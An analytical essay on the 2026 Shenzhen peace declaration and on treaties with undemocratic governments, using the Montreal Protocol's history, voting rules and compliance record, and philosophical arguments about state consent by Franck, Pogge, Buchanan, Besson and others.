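Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 and issued a four-point "Declaration toward Peace". They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the International Criminal Court.

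Each government listed its own country first in its version of the declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists China, Russia and the United States in that order, while the Russian text reproduced in Interfax's *Декларация глав России, Китая и США* (2026) lists Russia first. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) calls Xi "State Chairman", a literal translation of his Chinese title, whereas Xinhua uses "President". Some American critics of Beijing object to calling an unelected leader "President", but the White House may simply have preferred the literal translation.

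The peace declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin is not a treaty and does not need Senate approval. It contains no limits on weapons, no inspections and no date for talks. Putin said at a press conference that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, traces its sentence about nuclear war to Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and his joint statement with Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985. On 3 January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, China and Russia had joined the United States, Britain and France in affirming that sentence in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022).

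In the passage on the International Criminal Court, the three leaders used the principle of state consent in an unusual way. In treaty law, consent explains why a government must keep its promises. Here the leaders invoked it to protect officials from a court that none of their countries has joined and that has issued an arrest warrant for Putin. They called state consent and the immunity of state officials "of paramount importance" and agreed that the court must not abuse its jurisdiction. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that at the same meeting Xi asked the three countries to respect one another's political systems.

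Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, accused Trump of giving America's adversaries diplomatic legitimacy without securing real guarantees, according to *US After the "Trilateral" Meeting in China* on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. This recognition objection concerns the meeting more than the text. Republican senator Rick Scott hoped for progress but said he did not trust Xi or Putin. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research group, made the great-power objection: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." China had said much the same about Washington and Moscow in the 1960s.

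The declaration requires so little that few people had reason to reject it for having Chinese and Russian co-authors. Limits on Chinese weapons would test opinion better, but Beijing has long refused to negotiate them, arguing that the American and Russian arsenals are much larger. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with an agreement among the three countries to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, and China voluntarily gave notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. More ambitiously, all three could observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach soon. Without formal verification, though, such a promise could easily become unstable.

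## 1987 to today: the Montreal Protocol and China

For more than thirty years, China has accepted binding limits on chemicals that its factories make, although it has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments restrict gases that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. CFCs spread around the globe before they break down, so a large country outside the treaty could undo much of what its members achieved. Western governments therefore had a strong reason to want the Soviet Union and China to join.

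### The 1987 bargain and the Soviet factories

The United Nations Environment Programme's record of the final conference, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), lists 55 participating states. China and the Soviet Union sent delegations, and a Soviet delegate was one of two vice-presidents. But the drafting committee consisted of Canada, Argentina, Australia, France, Japan, Britain and the United States, all democracies at the time.

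The conference agreed to hold CFC consumption (production plus imports minus exports) at its 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20 per cent from July 1993 and halve it from July 1998. The United States had asked for a 95 per cent cut by the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years before making the cuts.

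The Soviet Union's five-year plan for 1986–90, which had the force of law, included new CFC plants that would have stood partly idle under the 1986 baseline. Article 2(6), without naming the Soviet Union, let an industrialized country add the output of an unfinished plant to its 1986 production. The plant had to be under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, provided for in national legislation before 1 January 1987, and finished by the end of 1990.

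Suppose a country made 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 and was building a plant that would make another 20,000. The clause would raise its baseline to 120,000 tonnes, so after the 50 per cent cut it could make 60,000 tonnes a year instead of 50,000. The extra production could not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person. For the Soviet Union, with about 280 million people, that limit was roughly 140,000 tonnes a year.

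The Soviet delegate still wanted his country to be able to honour its existing trade commitments, and he questioned the legal basis of articles that negotiators had written in the last few days. He said only that the protocol "seems to be ready for signing". The Soviet Union signed in December 1987 and ratified in 1988.

A one-party state's way of running its economy directly shaped this clause. The Los Angeles Times listed the clause among the protocol's loopholes, but the US Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0 in March 1988.

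American resistance had come earlier, from industry and from within the Reagan administration, and was mainly about cost. Companies that made or used CFCs warned that equipment worth some $135 billion depended on the chemicals. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Some critics also feared that American firms would lose business to producers in countries that stayed out, so they wanted more governments, including communist ones, to join the treaty. Reagan's economic advisers calculated that preventing skin cancers was worth far more than the controls would cost, and Reagan supported the treaty.

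### Why China stayed out until 1991

China used few CFCs per person in 1987, but refrigerator ownership was rising quickly. With about 1.1 billion people, it could have used up to 330,000 tonnes a year during the ten-year delay before having to cut back. Substitutes cost more, and Western companies owned much of the technology. China and India argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the change. At a conference in London in 1989, they asked for a fund and indicated that they would find it difficult to sign without one, according to a news story reposted by Sikh Heritage Education.

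Staying out of the protocol also restricted a country's trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. The protocol provided for a ban on imports from non-members of products that contained CFCs, which could have shut Chinese refrigerators out of foreign markets.

The members met in London in June 1990 to strengthen the protocol. China had not joined, so it had no vote, but the members needed its cooperation and negotiated with it and India over the terms for joining. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, the resulting plan was that developed countries would stop using CFCs during the 1990s and contribute to a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries, which would stop ten years later.

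Under the treaty, the fund pays "agreed incremental costs". If a Chinese factory switches from CFCs to a substitute, for example, the fund can pay for the new equipment the switch requires, but not for the rest of the factory. The first budget was $160 million over three years, and the members agreed to add as much as $80 million more if China and India joined.

A 14-member executive committee, seven from developing countries and seven from developed ones, decides how to spend the ozone fund's money. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. At the World Bank, by contrast, countries with larger financial shares have more votes. The ozone fund's donors gave up that advantage but kept enough votes to block any project that most of them opposed.

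The administration of President George H. W. Bush at first opposed a separate fund because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but it dropped its opposition shortly before the London meeting. Developing countries won another concession in the treaty text. According to *The London Amendment* (1990), from the Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's administrative office, their ability to comply "will depend upon" finance and technology from developed countries. A developing country that cannot meet its obligations because this help is inadequate can notify the secretariat. The other members may not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem.

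The London meeting took place a year after the Tiananmen killings, while Western governments still had sanctions on China. They nevertheless offered Beijing money to join, rather than arguing that it should have no part in writing environmental rules. According to Hansard (1991), at their June 1991 meeting the members welcomed China's announcement that it would accede and raised the fund to $200 million. China then became one of the first 15 countries to ratify the London Amendment, according to a list in Hansard's *Montreal Protocol*.

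### How a majority can tighten the rules

Members can change the Montreal Protocol in two ways. An amendment can add a new chemical or create an institution such as the Multilateral Fund, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment changes the amounts or deadlines for chemicals already on the list, and it binds every member, including any that voted against it.

The secretariat must circulate a country's proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. The members must then try to reach consensus and may vote only "as a last resort", according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. If the adjustment passes, the United Nations Secretary-General notifies the members. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after that notification under Article 2(9)(d), quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.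 Parliaments do not have to ratify it, and a country cannot exempt itself by objecting.

Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and the countries in favor had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. This gave the United States, Western Europe and Japan great influence because they used so much of them. The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with the current requirement that the two-thirds include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting.

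Suppose 150 members vote on an earlier deadline for a refrigerant, 110 of them developing countries and 40 developed. The proposal needs at least 100 votes in all, including 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. The result is as follows:

| Group | For | Against | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | 80 | 30 | 56 |
| Developed countries | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| All members | 101 | 49 | 100 |

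The proposal passes. Suppose the United States and Japan were among the 19 developed countries that voted no, and China, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam, all one-party states, were among the 80 developing countries that voted yes. The United States and Japan must still meet the new deadline. If the four one-party states had voted no, the proposal would have received only 97 yes votes and failed, so their votes decided a rule that binds two democracies that voted against it.

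The rule also protects democracies as a group. If all 110 developing countries vote yes but only 20 developed countries do, the proposal fails despite having 130 votes. Most developed members are democracies, so they can block an adjustment if nearly all of them oppose it. But neither China nor any single democracy has a veto.

In practice, the members have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so no democracy has lost such a vote. They have used the procedure to make major changes. The 1987 text had required developed countries only to halve their CFC use. The first adjustments, adopted in London on 29 June 1990, required them to end it by 2000. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

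In 1992 the members met in Copenhagen and brought that deadline forward to 1996. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* lists China and Cuba among the 75 members represented. The Copenhagen adjustments bound every member, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. In 2007 another adjustment brought the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) forward by ten years. These gases had replaced many CFCs, and China was their largest producer, so the procedure imposed costs on its industry as well.

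Lawyers usually reconcile the voting rule with state consent by arguing that countries accept the rule when they join. After its first four years, a member that finds an adjustment intolerable can also leave the protocol on one year's notice, but it would then face the remaining members' trade restrictions.

American lawyers have objected to letting international bodies make domestic law. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce decisions by the protocol's members about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The court said that treating such decisions as American law would raise serious constitutional questions about delegating power to an international body. The case did not concern an adjustment, and the court's concern would apply equally if every other member were a democracy.

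### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that was once commonly used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required all members to stop producing it by 2010, apart from a few permitted uses, and they had reported almost no production since 2006. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA reported that somebody was probably making it again.

The team used measurements of clean air at remote sites around the world. CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for about 52 years on average, so scientists can estimate how much ought to disappear each year. If the total falls by less than that, new emissions must have made up the difference:

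*emissions = yearly change in the atmospheric total + (total ÷ average lifetime)*

For example, if the atmosphere contains 5.6 million tonnes of CFC-11, about 108,000 tonnes should disappear in a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, the world must have emitted about 58,000. Some emissions are normal because old refrigerators and foam still leak. But the decline in CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012, and Montzka's team calculated that yearly emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Leaks from old products could not easily explain such a large rise. The amount in the northern hemisphere had also grown relative to the southern hemisphere, and samples from Hawaii suggested a source in eastern Asia.

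In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used measurements from two islands, Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, to look for the source. Instruments there detect short spikes of pollution when the wind comes from an industrial area. The researchers used weather models to trace where the air had been over the previous days. They then adjusted a map of possible emissions until it accounted for the size and timing of the spikes.

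"Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations", published in *Nature* in 2019, found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. This increase came mostly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions. The rest of the global rise remained unexplained, partly because the monitoring stations could not detect emissions from western China or large parts of the rest of the world.

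In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam manufacturers in ten provinces had told it they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand firms and said it had found too few violations to account for the emissions. It also tightened controls on the raw materials and prosecuted offenders. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced a manufacturer to ten months in prison for using about 850 tonnes of the gas.

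By 2019 emissions from eastern China had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the increase, according to a 2021 study led by Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea. Montzka's team found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Most of the new production had apparently stopped, though illegally made foam will keep leaking for decades.

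This large violation on Chinese territory went unexplained for about five years. A freer press or independent local campaigners might have exposed it sooner. The evidence suggests that companies broke Chinese law to save money, perhaps with help from negligent or corrupt local officials, whereas Soviet leaders organized the Biopreparat weapons programme themselves. The polluted air also drifted across China's borders, so scientists in neighbouring democracies could measure it without Beijing's permission. The members asked China for explanations and further reports, and no government left the protocol over the violation.

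### Kigali and China's status as a developing country

Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but trap a great deal of heat. The United States, Canada and Mexico began proposing limits on HFCs in 2009. China, this time negotiating as a full member of the protocol, resisted, as did India. China softened its position in 2013, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on the issue, but India kept opposing formal negotiations and did not put forward its own proposal until 2015. The negotiations ended in Kigali, Rwanda, on the morning of 15 October 2016, after delegates had worked through the night, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

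| Countries | First limits | Final reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries, including the United States | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, the Gulf states and a few others | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

China accepted the Kigali Amendment on 17 June 2021, according to ChemLinked's *China officially accept the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2021). The US Senate approved it on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. All 27 opponents were Republicans, but 21 Republicans voted in favour. American chemical companies supported the amendment because they had invested in substitutes and wanted to sell them abroad.

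The main dispute about China was over its place in the second group. The protocol's members drew up a list of developing countries in 1989, and a country on it qualified for later deadlines if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person. The protocol has no rule for removing a country from the group as it becomes richer. By 2022 China had the world's second-largest economy and was the leading producer of HFCs, but it still had nine more years than the United States to complete a smaller cut. It could also receive money from the Multilateral Fund, to which the United States contributed.

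Republican senators such as John Barrasso of Wyoming argued that treating China as a developing country gave a competitor an advantage at the expense of American taxpayers. China's defenders could answer that its income per person was still far below the American level, and that developed countries had been using the controlled chemicals for much longer. The income argument had become weaker since 1990, when China was poor and had a small chemical industry. A single classification based on past consumption does not distinguish well between China and a country such as Malawi.

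Dan Sullivan of Alaska and Mike Lee of Utah proposed a declaration that China was not a developing country. It also required the Secretary of State to propose removing China from the 1989 list. The Senate adopted it by 96 votes to 0, with both supporters and opponents of the amendment voting in favor. China still kept its status, because changing it required the other members' agreement.

Rivalry with China probably mattered as well as China's wealth. The Senate did not ask for the removal of South Korea, a rich democracy that is also on the list, though South Korea had agreed not to take money from the fund. But Sullivan's proposal would have left China a full member with a vote on future adjustments, and would not have changed China's part in writing the amendment. A senator who thought Communist Party rule made the text illegitimate would have needed a different remedy. No prominent opponent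 seems to have made that argument in 2022 or in the debates of the 1980s, although some of the 27 senators who voted no may have privately agreed with it.

### Compliance and funding in 2026

By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all of them had met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Members had also eliminated 99.5 per cent of the chemicals that destroy ozone.

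The members returned to Kigali in November 2026 to decide the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2027–29. The protocol's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reported that the members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money and the rest was left over from earlier years.

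The previous three-year budget had been a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The secretariat called the new sum adequate, but many delegates said it was less than developing countries needed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Under the 1990 bargain, a serious shortage would give developing countries a legal argument for missing their targets.

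The members also discussed HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. Atmospheric measurements show much higher emissions than governments report. China makes more HCFC-22 than any other country, and studies using the same kind of evidence as the CFC-11 investigation have traced a large share of HFC-23 emissions to its eastern provinces. IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, described the gaps between measured and reported emissions as one of the more contentious issues at the members' 2025 meeting.

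In 2026 the members asked their scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, because possible host countries worried about legal liability and control over their data.

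## Since 1990: philosophers and lawyers on treaties with undemocratic governments

Politicians who debated treaties with Moscow argued about Soviet honesty, conquests and missiles, but rarely about whether Soviet leaders had any right to make promises for the people they ruled. Philosophers and lawyers developed this authorization objection mainly after 1990. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf!* (2018) lists several reasons why international law had previously paid little attention to democracy. Lawyers considered how a state formed its government to be its own business and left the study of democracy to other disciplines. Most international organizations stayed neutral about how their members governed themselves. The United States also needed allies whose governments would not have passed a democratic test.

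The scholars who developed the objection were thinking mostly about coups, debts and military intervention. They said much less about arms control, so readers have to work out what their arguments imply for a treaty like the test ban.

### Franck's right to democratic government

Thomas Franck, a law professor at New York University, wrote *The Emerging Right to Democratic Governance* (1992) as the Soviet Union was falling apart. The paper opens with Secretary of State James Baker's remark that legitimacy comes from the will of the people and not from the barrel of a gun. Baker was reversing a saying of Mao Zedong's. Franck paired the remark with a comment by a Soviet lieutenant colonel who had sided against the coup of August 1991.

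Franck claimed that democracy was becoming an entitlement under international law, and that governments would increasingly need their people's consent to win acceptance abroad. He based this on older rights to self-determination, free expression and political participation, and on what governments were doing. He counted more than 110 governments that had legally committed themselves to open, multiparty elections by late 1991, most of them within the previous decade. When soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991, the Organization of American States and the UN General Assembly condemned the coup, as *Introduction to the Symposium on Thomas Franck Emerging Right to Democratic Governance* recounts. The soldiers controlled the country, but other governments still treated Aristide as its president.

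Someone could extend Franck's claim to treaties as follows:

1. A government may act for its people abroad only if it rules with their consent.
2. Only free elections can show that consent.
3. Making a treaty is one way of acting for a people.
4. Therefore, a government that has not won a free election cannot make treaties for its people.

The best reply is that this reasoning would rule out far more than treaties. If an unelected government cannot act for its country, it also cannot send ambassadors, protect its citizens abroad or object when a foreign army arrives to install an elected rival. The American lawyer Michael Reisman used roughly the last of these claims to defend the 1989 invasion of Panama. Franck saw the danger and wanted every state to renounce the use of force to spread democracy without Security Council approval.

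States did not follow the argument to its conclusion either. China acceded to the NPT in March 1992, two months after Franck's article appeared, and the United States accepted the accession as valid. Governments have also applied the democratic test unevenly. When Egypt's army removed an elected president in 2013, the American government avoided deciding whether to call the removal a coup.

### Tesón's test for a binding treaty

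Fernando Tesón drew a stricter conclusion than Franck. He started from Immanuel Kant's 1795 argument that lasting peace required states with republican constitutions. In *The Kantian Theory of International Law* (1992), he defended Kant's view that international law and justice at home are fundamentally connected. He later proposed, in *A Philosophy of International Law*, that a treaty should bind only if a genuinely representative government consented to it.

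His proposal gives the exile's complaint, "Nobody in my country chose these men," the form of an argument:

1. A promise binds people only if they made it or authorized someone to make it for them.
2. People who can neither choose nor remove their rulers have not authorized them.
3. Therefore, a treaty that such rulers sign does not bind the people.

A rule that dictators cannot bind their countries by treaty is meant to deny them privileges, but it would also release them from obligations that protect other countries. Suppose a dictator signs a ban on missile defences with a democracy and then builds some. If the treaty never bound his country, the democracy cannot complain of a broken promise. The dictator could even cite his own failure to hold elections as an excuse. The democracy would also be free to build missile defences, because it gave its promise in return for one that was not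 binding.

A defender of such treaties can avoid this result by distinguishing the ruler's promises from the people's. If a man hijacks a bus and promises the police that he will not drive it into a crowd, he ought to keep his word. The passengers never chose him, but he controls the bus. Leonid Brezhnev similarly controlled the Soviet missile factories and could promise what he would do with them, whatever the Soviet public thought of him.

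This defence does not explain why the promise should bind a later, elected government. For START I, the four successor states resolved this question by taking on the Soviet obligations themselves, so their people were at least somewhat better represented when the treaty came into force than when the Soviet Union signed it.

### Pogge on selling and borrowing in a country's name

The philosopher Thomas Pogge focused on what recognition allows a ruler to do. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he compared a coup to a robbery. People who buy goods from armed warehouse robbers do not become the owners, but people who buy a country's oil from armed men who have overpowered its government do, and courts abroad will protect their property. Pogge called the power to make such sales the international resource privilege. He used the term "borrowing privilege" for the matching power to take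 out loans that the country must repay.

His argument runs:

1. Foreign governments, banks and companies let whoever controls a country sell its resources and borrow in its name.
2. The money helps rulers stay in power without popular support, leaves their people with the debts and gives ambitious officers a reason to attempt a coup.
3. Those who uphold a rule that predictably does such harm share responsibility for it.
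4. Therefore, they should stop treating these sales and loans as binding on the people.

Pogge suggested that a new democracy could write into its constitution that it will not repay loans made to any future government that seizes power unlawfully. An international panel would decide whether a government had done so. Banks would then be more reluctant to lend to a junta, and plotters would have less to gain. A critic can object that cutting off a ruler's income may also hurt his subjects, as sanctions on Iraq did in the 1990s, but refusing a new loan is much milder than stopping a country's trade.

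In later essays Pogge added a treaty privilege, a ruler's power to commit a whole population to international agreements. With this addition, his argument could apply to the test ban. Whether it does depends on the second premise, because a treaty may do none of the harm that a loan does.

### A dictator's loan and a test ban

Suppose the dictator of a country of ten million people borrows $1 billion from foreign banks at 6 per cent, repayable in equal annual instalments over 20 years. He spends most of it on secret police to oppress the population and steals the rest, sending it to an account abroad. The country owes about $87 million a year, or nearly $9 per inhabitant. After five years a revolution drives him out, and the new, elected government inherits the remaining 15 payments, about $1.3 billion in all.

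The same dictator also signs a treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, again without asking his people. But the treaty restricts him and his generals, and its main effect on everyone else is to reduce the radioactive fallout that reaches their lungs and food.

| | The loan | The test ban |
|---|---|---|
| What the ruler gains | Cash for his police and himself | Some prestige, and savings on tests |
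| What his subjects gain | Nothing | Less fallout from tests at home and abroad |
| What his subjects lose | Their taxes, for 20 years | The option of testing in the air |
| How a later government can get out | Repay or default | Give notice and leave |

Pogge's second premise is true of the loan but largely false of the test ban. Refusing to lend to the dictator protects the people who would have to repay, while refusing to sign the ban with him exposes them to more fallout. Villagers near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, had no say in the 1963 treaty, but they had more to gain from it than most American voters.

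The exile could answer that helping people is different from asking them. This is a fair objection to the dictator, who should have asked, but a weaker one to the treaty, because scrapping the ban would not give anyone a vote. To reject the ban on these grounds, the exile would have to hold that an unelected ruler seriously wrongs people whenever he commits them to something, even if it protects them and a later government can undo it. A few philosophers may say so, but the wrong seems small compared with the fallout.

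Not every security agreement protects a ruler's subjects. At Yalta in February 1945, the United States and Britain each made an agreement with the Soviet Union about returning one another's liberated citizens. British and American soldiers then forced many Soviet citizens to go home, where some faced labour camps or execution. Those people could strongly object that Stalin had no right to make agreements about them. A loan, on the other hand, can help a ruler's subjects by paying for clean water. Whether an agreement involves money or weapons is only a rough guide to who bears the burden, which is what matters.

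The Montreal Protocol falls between the two examples. It brought money to factories in China and raised the price of some goods for Chinese consumers, who had no vote on either effect. But the fund pays for specified equipment changes, so the money is harder to spend on police, and everyone benefits from protecting the ozone layer.

### Buchanan on consent without legitimacy

Allen Buchanan attacked the idea that a government's consent can justify international rules at all. Buchanan, in *The Legitimacy of the International Legal System*, rejected the dominant view among international lawyers that legitimacy comes from consent, and argued that it depends on justice. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, put the argument briefly:

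1. A state can pass on legitimacy to an institution only if the state has legitimacy itself.
2. Many states are undemocratic, systematically violate their citizens' rights and are therefore illegitimate.
3. When such a state consents, "there is no legitimacy to transfer".
4. Therefore, state consent alone cannot make an institution legitimate.

Buchanan's argument is probably the strongest philosophical challenge to relying on a one-party state's signature, but it doesn't establish that a treaty with that signature is illegitimate. If two doctors and a layman all recommend an operation, the advice may be excellent even though the layman's opinion adds nothing. The argument shows only that defenders of the NPT or the test ban must justify those treaties by something besides the Soviet Union's agreement.

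Buchanan and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, also denied that the consent of democracies is enough. A weak democracy may join the World Trade Organization because it would lose too much by staying out, so its consent is hardly voluntary. Officials make many decisions that voters never see. Democratic governments answer to their own citizens, but their rules also affect foreigners. So even if democracies alone had written the NPT, Buchanan and Keohane would still have asked how it treated everyone else, much as India and Brazil did in 1968.

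They proposed a standard that asks for less than full justice, since people disagree about justice and still need institutions. First, they presume that an institution is illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to it. It must also meet three conditions:

- *Minimal moral acceptability*: it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence.
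- *Comparative benefit*: it provides benefits that people could not get without it, and no feasible alternative would clearly do better.
- *Institutional integrity*: its conduct does not depart grossly from its own rules and goals.

Finally, the institution must be open enough for outsiders to criticize it and press for changes in its goals.

Buchanan and Keohane developed their standard with bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, but much of it also applies to treaties. The Montreal Protocol meets it well, because independent scientists can check the treaty's results and the members regularly revise its limits. The NPT does less well on integrity, because its nuclear members have made slow progress on the disarmament they promised to negotiate. The BWC gave its members no reliable way to discover that the Soviet Union was breaking it. Buchanan and Keohane favor trying to reform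 a legitimate but flawed institution before rejecting it, and most governments took this approach to the BWC.

None of the conditions concerns who wrote the text. A treaty that democracies helped write and still support would pass the presumption about democracies, but one that only one-party states supported would fail it. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) treats the proposal as an example of functionalism, the view that institutions exist to achieve certain goals of common welfare. A sceptic could add that somebody must choose those goals. In the 1960s the American and Soviet governments thought the main goal was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, while many other governments cared at least as much about reducing existing arsenals.

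### Why count every government's consent?

Some writers argue that international law should count every government's consent, including a dictator's, because requiring consent protects weak countries. Powerful states often try to impose rules on weak ones, and a weak state can refuse if no rule binds it without its agreement. If outsiders could set aside the consent of any government they judged illegitimate, powerful states would do most of the judging, and a small country with a bad ruler would also lose its protection against foreigners.

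Roth reaches a similar conclusion by starting from disagreement about political morality. In *Sovereign Equality and Moral Disagreement* (2011), he defends an international order that countries with very different political ideals can share. People disagree, sometimes violently, about who should govern a country, and foreign governments are seldom neutral judges. Roth therefore defends the traditional test of effective control, without claiming that a ruler who passes it deserves to govern.

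Buchanan and Keohane reply that requiring every state's consent would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies" over any institution, however valuable. They also think that weak states, which outnumber strong ones in most international bodies, have more to fear from powerful states acting outside these bodies than within them. This reply works best against a requirement of unanimity. Roth can accept that some dictatorships will stay out of a treaty and still insist that they be allowed to join.

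Carmen Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, doubts that consent protects weak states as well as its defenders suppose. States can refuse a treaty, accept it with reservations or leave it, and powerful states use these freedoms best. China, Cuba, Vietnam and Russia are among the countries that have rejected the Vienna Convention's procedures for settling disputes about whether a treaty is invalid. A weak state that signed under duress therefore finds it harder to get an impartial ruling against one of them. Pavel concludes that every state needs some rules that no state can refuse.

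But Pavel also thinks that international law should protect states whatever their form of government. A dictatorship disables its people's power to govern themselves, but they may recover it, and foreigners should leave them a country to govern if they do. This is a reason to respect a one-party state's borders, and to make treaties with it that keep its territory habitable and leave a future democracy free to withdraw.

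The argument about weak states applies less to the Soviet Union and China, which hardly needed protection from being bullied into treaties they helped write. The states that needed a right to refuse were more often those that had no part in the drafting, such as Tanzania and Zambia, which voted against the NPT resolution in 1968.

### Besson's exemption for democracies

Samantha Besson, a Swiss lawyer, takes a position between Buchanan and the defenders of consent. In *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016), she agrees with Buchanan that consent does not make law legitimate, since consenting to do something wrong does not create a duty to do it. She also points out that a multilateral treaty can be valid without any particular state's consent, although it does not bind a state that has not consented.

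In her view, international law gets its authority mainly by coordinating people who need to act together but reasonably disagree about how. For example, a rule about which side of the road to drive on is useful even to drivers who would have chosen the other side. She adapts the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that a rule has authority over people if following it helps them do what they already have good reason to do.

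On this view, a treaty does not morally bind a democracy that refuses it, though it may be valid law for other states. The democracy's citizens have an equal say in governing themselves, and outsiders should respect this by letting their state decide. Besson (2017), in *Law Beyond the State*, adds that requiring equal consent helps small states resist domination by large ones.

A dictatorship cannot claim this exemption on its citizens' behalf, because it does not treat them as political equals. The authorization objection suggests that an unelected government should have less power to join a treaty, whereas under Besson's account it has less moral freedom to stay out of one. If a treaty banning nuclear tests had legitimate authority because it solved a problem that no country could solve alone, India, as a democracy, could refuse it and have no moral duty to obey it. China could still have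 that duty even if it never signed.

If China signs, its signature neither creates nor damages the treaty's authority, which already existed for reasons unrelated to China. Besson's account therefore offers little support for rejecting a treaty because a one-party state helped to write it, provided that democracies were free to refuse it.

Besson limits this exemption even for democracies. Their consent must be free, informed and fairly given, and no state may use a refusal to escape a basic duty such as the ban on torture. She allows that democracy comes by degrees, and that one could see every state as a democracy in the making, but she denies the exemption to states below a minimum standard. The harder problem is who decides which states meet it. A powerful country could easily abuse a rule that lets it tell its less democratic neighbours that their refusals do not count. Besson accepts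 that, legally, states acquire obligations only by consenting in some form, so her distinction mostly affects how we should judge a refusal.

In *From Equal State Consent to Equal Public Participation in International Organizations*, Besson and Martí worry about who speaks for people in non-democratic states. Using the Democracy Index, they estimate that at least half of the world's states are non-democratic. They write that letting these governments consent to international law "leaves their citizens unrepresented". In most cases, they would give states a right to participate instead of a veto. They would also bring cities, regions and private organizations into international bodies as additional representatives.

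This could help people whose national government ignores them, but it would do much less in a one-party state where the party also chooses mayors and controls private organizations. Besson and José Luis Martí also point out that citizens of democracies may have little control over what their diplomats agree to. If a lack of popular control made a treaty illegitimate, the legitimacy of some treaties between democracies would also be in doubt.

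### Rawls: toleration or a truce?

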